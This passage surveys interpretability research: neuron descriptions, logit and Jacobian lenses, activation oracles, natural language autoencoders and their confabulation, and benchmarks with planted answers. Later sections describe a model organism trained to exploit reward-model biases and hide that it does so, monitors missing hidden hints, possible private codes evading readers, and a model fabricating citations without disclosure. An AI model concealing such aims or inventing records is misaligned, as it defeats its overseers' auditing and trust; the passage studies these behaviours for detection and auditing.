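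- Given a description, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing an ablated neuron with its simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to repair. This test covered only strong activations.
- Texts that a model wrote from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

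The second result is the most persuasive because it measures the model's behaviour, which addresses part of what Huang and colleagues found lacking. The first is easier to achieve than it sounds, since random text contains few near misses. The third shows that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the description "2000" would pass this test for a neuron that fires on "2000" even if the neuron also fired on pizza.

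Restricting the simulation to strong activations makes sense if weak ones have little effect. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, and that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This may be compatible with Oikarinen and Weng's finding, though it seems to contradict it, because the top 3 per cent of activations is a far wider range than the 20 strongest texts out of 50,000. A description based only on those texts could still miss much of the neuron's influence.

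The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining one prediction of a larger model could involve many more of them.

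testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but emphasises that its results depend on the texts studied. Researchers turned to interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may not help there. This is Bolukbasi's objection again, and better tools for writing descriptions don't answer it by themselves.

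*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of Huang's co-authors, considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals. That estimate could be right even if most neurons had readable labels, because a list of labels doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

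Descriptions of neurons may be better if they cover what a neuron outputs as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two contexts, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts seem unrelated apart from this output, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

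*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, passages that strongly activated them, and the words they promote. The selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because descriptions were only one of the three sources used to select neurons, the results don't show how well descriptions alone would have worked.

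## Translating activations into words

A neuron's description should hold for every text in which the neuron fires. Sometimes researchers want to know something narrower, such as what information a model holds at one word of one conversation. An activation reader turns the activation at that word into text.

| Reader | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | A ranked list of tokens | None |
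| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | None, though researchers first measure average effects over 1,000 prompts |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Questions about activations, with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | A description in a few short paragraphs | Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it |

The two lenses can only rank tokens. Oracles and NLAs generate free-form text, so they can express much more, but they can also confabulate, meaning they make fluent but false claims about the model or its input.

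### Reading tokens with a lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in a 2020 forum post, decodes an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one. It normalises the activation, applies the model's unembedding matrix, $W_U$, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This treats a direction in the residual stream as having the same meaning in every layer. The approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, but in early layers the lists are often unreadable.

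The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, defines it by how a small change in an activation affects the final activations at that position and every later one, on average:

$$J_\ell = \mathrm{mean}_{\,s \le u}\;\frac{\partial x_{L,u}}{\partial x_{\ell,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,x_{\ell,s})\big)$$

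Here $x_{\ell,s}$ is the activation at layer ℓ and position s, L is the last layer, and the mean covers many prompts and every position u from s onwards. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging matters because the effect on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to that prompt.

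In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit.

The lens can read only a small part of an activation. The researchers approximated activations as a sum of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, each corresponding to one token. This sum never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

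The part of an activation made of lens directions is small but has a large effect on the model's output. In one test, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into a part made of lens directions, which typically held 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced the lens part with that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5 per cent. Some of this difference is true by definition, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output tokens.

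A word's absence from the lens's top tokens is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the top tokens. The word did appear there when they gave the model the same passage and asked which part of speech would come next. The lens also misses concepts that no single token expresses, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

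### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Run the target model on a text and save its activations at several token positions, in their case the last ten.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the same number of placeholder tokens, followed by a question.
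3. At an early layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step uses the formula

$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

where $r_k$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder k, $h_k$ is the saved activation, and s is a strength, normally 1. The oracle receives only the direction of $h_k$, rescaled to the length of its own activation.

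The oracle and the target are usually the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2025, trained an oracle's adapter on about a million examples. The training tasks included answering questions about a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), answering yes-or-no questions, and predicting the words around a saved activation.

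An oracle's answer doesn't show how reliable it is. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways to estimate reliability, using target models fine-tuned to hint at one of 20 secret words without writing it. The oracle saw the target's activations but not its text. They tested each method on each of four oracles with 6,000 samples, which covered every combination of the 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question. Without the activations, an oracle would receive the same input for every word, so it could be right at most one time in twenty.

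The simplest method is to ask the oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Another is to sample 20 answers and use the share that agree. Forced choice means calculating how likely the oracle is to give each of the 20 words and picking the most likely. The separation score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

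| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Separation, stated number | Separation, agreement | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated samples was the most reliable guide for free-text answers. Its percentages came closer to the true accuracy after the team tuned the randomness of the sampling, which required only five known secret words.

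Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing. Under forced choice, it picked the right word for a third to a half of those same samples. A vague answer is therefore poor evidence that the activations lack the information. But forced choice needs a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective doesn't have one. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the auditor use agreement, or the probability the oracle assigned to its answer, to decide which answers to check first.

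### Oracles with blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles became worse at reading a particular model after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained a separate oracle on each copy.

When models were fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, with no ordinary conversations mixed in, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 per cent. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave a low probability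 to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite.

The oracle still carried information about the word. A linear probe on a late layer could identify it far more often than chance, although the logit lens often ranked it poorly there. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other layers. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and so didn't help distinguish one answer from another. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments don't test this explanation, and they cover only one base model and five words.

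An auditor may train an oracle on a suspicious model to read it better, but this is risky in practice. If that oracle finds nothing, the auditor should also try one trained on the original model.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

The wording of a question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles and found that simply rewording the questions moved their scores up or down by 10 per cent. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

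The team's main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, explains activations without taking a question as input. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and outputs an estimate of h. It keeps only the layers up to the one h came from and adds a learned linear map and offset, which convert its last activation into the estimate.

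Untrained copies don't work. The verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. The team therefore begins with a warm start. They cut texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

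They then train both models to minimise the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The team first scales every activation to length 1. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the same score researchers report for SAEs. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

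The reconstructor learns by regression, since each explanation comes with the correct activation. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because there is no correct explanation to copy. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions. A KL penalty discourages it from drifting far from the writing style it learned in the warm start.

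FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations describe something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation:

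$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

where α sets the strength. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA trained at a different layer.

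The edit might have just made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The team edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, and the model gave more odd numbers with the resulting vector than with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

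Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker interpretation, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. On this view the activation influences the choice but might represent the instructions rather than a belief. The experiment can't distinguish the two interpretations because both predict the same result.

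Explanations have also led researchers to facts they could check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The team suspected faulty training examples and found some with the prompt translated into English but the answer still in the original language. Anthropic has since used NLAs to audit models before release, including to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so.

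### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain plainly false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract claims they could check against the input. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in explanations of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads explanations for their themes and gives more weight to repeated claims.

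The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose, even though deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. That difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, tested whether the reconstructor in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B depends on specific claims. It reversed the claims one at a time and checked whether the reconstruction changed accordingly. It found a detectable dependence for only about 2 per cent of the prominent specific claims. If the reconstructor does not use a detail, the loss does not penalise the verbaliser for getting it wrong.

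In open models, confabulation can increase during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the NLA recipe on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims that the input contradicted or failed to support increased. That share was between 76 and 93 per cent in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, because an explanation may mention something the model expects to come next.

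The explanations were still useful. A language model that read only an explanation could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. An explanation with invented details can still convey the topic, as when a made-up quotation about a Korean king indicates that the text concerns Korean history. That is enough for many purposes, but it would be a mistake to quote the explanation as a record of what the model was thinking.

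Researchers can catch an explanation's false claims about the input by reading the input, but they have no comparable text for checking a claim that the model is planning to mislead someone. Blank and colleagues, cited in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), argue that if a method's checkable claims are largely false, its other claims deserve little trust.

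### Why reconstruction cannot certify meaning

A high FVE might seem to show that an explanation is accurate. Denamganaï proves that it can't guarantee this. Take an NLA and a relabelling σ, a reversible rule that replaces every possible explanation with another. Apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and make the reconstructor undo σ before it does anything else. Then

$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

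where ∘ means applying one step after another, starting from the right. The two changes cancel out, so every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is any score calculated from the reconstructions.

Suppose σ swaps "trademark" and "copyright". Given a conversation about trademarks, the new verbaliser outputs an explanation that the user is asking about copyright. The new reconstructor swaps the word back and recovers the activation exactly as well as the old one did, even though the explanation misleads anyone who reads it.

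Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting explanations. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording or word order unlikely. But the test can miss a consistent change of meaning, because a paraphrase of the relabelled explanation would still contain "copyright" and the reconstructor would still swap it back.

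The proof rules out a threshold, such as an FVE of 0.8, above which readers could trust the words. It doesn't show that trained NLAs have swapped meanings. The warm start and the KL penalty both favor ordinary English, and Denamganaï allows that NLAs with better reconstruction may tend to be more accurate in practice.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner, described by Denamganaï, comes closer to real training. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the explanations used for the warm start. One that started from implausible claims reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. A language model judged 0.7 per cent of that NLA's claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent of the standard version's. The standard version had started at 21 per cent, so reinforcement learning had made its claims less plausible too. The judge's reliability is uncertain, but by its ratings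 the two NLAs differed about tenfold in plausibility despite nearly equal reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld make a related argument in philosophical terms. Reconstruction rewards an explanation for identifying an activation, which a sentence can do without describing the activation correctly. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

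### Choosing the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï then tested whether explanations help someone tell a true account from a false one. The test used released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 96 real chatbot conversations and for Gemma-3-12B on 93.

For each conversation, a language model wrote a short description of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for. It then made up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed to something that wasn't in the conversation. A second language model, the monitor, read either the transcript or the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation, and then had to pick the true description.

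The wording of a line-up can give the answer away, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving each monitor the evidence from a different conversation. The gain is how far the right evidence moves the monitor from this floor towards a perfect score:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The score is the share of rival accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one. With Qwen's explanations, the monitor scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score of 1. With Gemma's explanations, the gain was about 25 per cent. Monitors that read the transcript gained between 92 and 100 per cent.

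The explanations were much better for identifying the conversation. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the monitor with Qwen's explanations scored 0.857. This is what one would expect if the explanations are reliable about themes but not details.

A private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor doesn't explain the poor result. Denamganaï also used reconstructors as monitors, comparing the vectors they produced for the explanation and for each account. Given Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor distinguished true accounts from rivals about as well as Qwen's own did. Gemma's explanations showed some sign of a private code, however, since Gemma's own reconstructor did better with them than Qwen's did when the accounts kept their original wording.

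Other methods of reading activations didn't solve the problem either. Replacing the explanation with an oracle's answer gave a gain of 19 per cent for Gemma, and the logit lens gave at most 7 per cent. The oracle could have done better with a more suitable question and layer, because Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text" and mainly used a layer it wasn't trained on.

The comparison with the transcript exaggerates the NLA's failure in two ways. A language model that read the transcript had already removed any rival account it couldn't reject, which made the line-ups easy for a monitor with the same transcript. The activation may also have lost the details, so that no reader could recover them from it. A general-purpose linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17 per cent, and about 5 per cent after the true account was paraphrased, which would have removed wording it shared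 with the rivals. The line-up therefore shows that explanations are a poor basis for choosing between similar accounts, but not how much of the failure is due to the verbaliser.

### A hint that the explanations leave out

Denamganaï's second experiment starts from information known to be in the activation. Each model gave single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model answered B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model had given without it. In both cases, the transcript with the hint shows the hint followed by the letter it points to, so only the run without the hint reveals the difference.

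A linear probe could distinguish the two kinds of case using the activation just before the answer. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen for two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Denamganaï chose this token position because the probe worked best there on Qwen, which may have inflated Qwen's scores, but reused it for Gemma.

None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. They described the question and the fact that an answer was due. Monitors that read the explanations gained at most 8 per cent.

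Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to a right one. Anyone who knew the correct answers could guess which hints had mattered without knowing anything about the model. Denamganaï therefore repeated the analysis on questions that the model got wrong even without a hint, where this shortcut is useless. Qwen's probe still scored 0.84 on one set of questions, and the explanations still gave little help.

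This is stronger evidence against the verbaliser than the line-up is, because the probe shows that the information was available. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction, while the NLA had to mention the hint unprompted. An explanation of a different token might also have mentioned it. However, an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't train the probe, and that is when an NLA should be most useful. If an explanation doesn't mention a hint, or anything else, that is no reason to conclude that it had no influence.

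### Reducing confabulation

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. A reconstructor has to return a single vector, so its best answer depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. With activations of length 1, the lowest expected loss for an explanation z is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where μ(z) is that average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero. The loss is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbaliser earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

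Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies midway between right and up, the explanation "horizontal" is enough to show that the original activation points right, so the verbaliser now earns a reward for it.

On the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept much of the improvement in usefulness, while confabulation grew less than under the standard method. The explanations had fewer contradictions and unclear sentences. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so it can favor a false claim that improves the prediction. Lek and colleagues chose not to check claims against the input during training because doing so could teach the verbaliser to describe the text instead of what the activation contains.

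In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with another set of changes, which also let an NLA use several layers and token positions. They tested whether explanations reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or identify something the model made up. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell, so the NLA with the best reconstruction may not be the best one to use.

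## Testing methods where the right answer is known

Researchers can also test a method by comparing its findings with a known answer, as Korznikov and colleagues did when they used artificial activations to test SAEs. For a whole model, the known answer usually comes from one of three sources.

| Source | What researchers know | What a correct finding shows |
|---|---|---|
| A network built to run a chosen algorithm | Which parts carry out which steps | The method can locate that mechanism in that network |
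| A model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden property | What the property is and how the model acquired it | The method can reveal the property, though not necessarily how the model stores it |
| A pair of runs, with and without a cue | Whether the cue changed the answer | The method can detect the cue's influence, though not the steps in between |

Pairs of runs need no planted mechanism, so they also work on the models people actually use.

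### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can derive a network's weights from a program instead of training the network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. They compare interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

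Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. This makes the networks unusually easy to interpret. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it wrote did the same job as the originals. A method that works on compiled networks could still fail on trained ones, whose weights are messier, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

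### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks that ran known algorithms but had more ordinary weights. They started from a method by Geiger and colleagues that assigns each step of an algorithm to certain parts of a network, then trains the network to pass interchange intervention tests on those parts.

The remaining parts are unconstrained, so they can affect the output when they shouldn't. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and a network adds up three nodes. Node A holds 3x + 2, B holds x, and C holds −x. For x = 1, the network correctly gives 5. If A takes its value from a run with x = 4, the network gives 14, as the algorithm would. But if only B takes its value from that run, the answer changes from 5 to 8, even though B doesn't correspond to any part of the algorithm.

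Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, for parts that have no assigned step:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct answer for input b, and $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the network's answer on b when part V takes the value it has on input s. In the example, the penalty would push the network to stop using B and C.

Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 of these networks. One implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, and the rest implement compiled programs. The team trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the expected answer every time on held-out inputs.

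The planted circuit is known to be correct only under the kind of intervention used in training. Mean-ablating parts outside the circuit didn't change the model's answers, but zero-ablating them sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### Which methods find the planted circuit

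The team used the 16 main networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. They scored each method by how well it ranked the connections inside the planted circuit above those outside it.

ACDC, which intervenes on connections and keeps the ones that matter, did best overall. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients instead of running them, did poorly in its basic form. A version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time.

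An earlier comparison found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Those circuits are incomplete, so a method would have scored lower for finding a real connection that people had missed.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these small networks won't give faithful results on large language models, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. They found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right answer. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and ordinary networks might not have this problem. The ranking of methods also may not hold for language models, because the results date from 2024 and come from networks that each perform a single small task.

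### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

A model organism can be as large as a commercial model, because researchers only have to add the hidden property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on one that Samuel Marks and others had built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. This model's training included documents about a fake Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

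An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the published version of this test. The agent could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just list odd behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes.

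Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs found the cause in 12 to 15 per cent of audits, even without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs found it in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs clearly helped, but agents that had them still missed the cause in most audits.

Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often looked for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately without any interpretability tool. NLAs gave them no further benefit. Agents that could search all the data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. NLAs helped those agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

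SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but not with one trained without them. For this audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text.

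This comparison is less equal than it looks because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the fake study. Its explanations sometimes named the study, but that information could have come from either the activation or the verbaliser's own weights. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden aim, but it matters for any claim about what the activation contains. A useful null control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the explanations still referred to reward models, that information would be coming from the verbaliser.

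### The grading rule and the choice of layer

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the audit reports using a rubric adapted from Bricken and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the original rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus's grades agreed with theirs. They then froze the rubric and used it to grade every run.

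The change is reasonable, since an agent that can't see the training data has to rely on other evidence. But it favors the kind of evidence that NLAs provide. The researchers adjusted the rubric to achieve agreement on the 22 reports, so that agreement isn't an independent check. Grading every report under both rubrics would show how much of the NLAs' advantage depends on the new clause.

The result also depends on the layer. The team trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the reward-model terms that would have explained them. The team also used that depth for its general tests of NLAs on other Claude models. An auditor who had used it here, without the earlier finding, might well have noticed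 the biases without discovering their connection to reward models.

The later layer's failure is some evidence against the idea that the verbaliser was only recalling the study. If the later NLAs also began as copies of the audited model, they had learned about the study too, but their outputs didn't mention it.

### Hidden knowledge, misleading hints and invented records

Bazzani and Mossing designed smaller tests that resemble parts of an audit, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B.

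The first test is for latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but can't or won't report when asked. It covers a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language, and excludes texts that give the answer away. Qwen guessed each attribute from either the text itself or the NLA's explanations of a few activations. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The test will become less useful as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 could infer these attributes from the text alone much better than Qwen could.

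In the test of misleading hints, Qwen saw 30 examples in which a black square marked the correct option, then answered a multiple-choice question in which the square marked a wrong one. Bazzani and Mossing also ran the question without the square. They counted Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option with the square but answered correctly without it, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer both times. They asked each version five times and dropped questions on which fewer than four answers agreed, so random variation is unlikely to explain a change. This left 438 influenced and 438 uninfluenced cases, matched for difficulty. A language model then read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the hint had influenced Qwen.

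Qwen was wrong in both groups, so knowing the correct answers doesn't reveal which group a case belongs to. Denamganaï's main hint test was weaker in this respect, because knowing the correct answers did reveal the group.

In the last test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the tasks where Qwen reliably made up the missing information without disclosing it, and checked whether the NLA described the information as fake. On transcripts with nothing made up, the test raised a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

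### Why longer training can make an NLA worse

After the first 100 of 500 iterations in Bazzani and Mossing's training runs, scores fell on two tasks, identifying a book's period and naming a plausible method that Qwen had used to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that an explanation has limited space, so training may replace facts that help an auditor with facts that help the reconstructor. For instance, repeating the original text word for word would help reconstruction but tell an auditor nothing new.

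After the early gains, the score for misleading hints barely changed, whatever the researchers altered. They suggest the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

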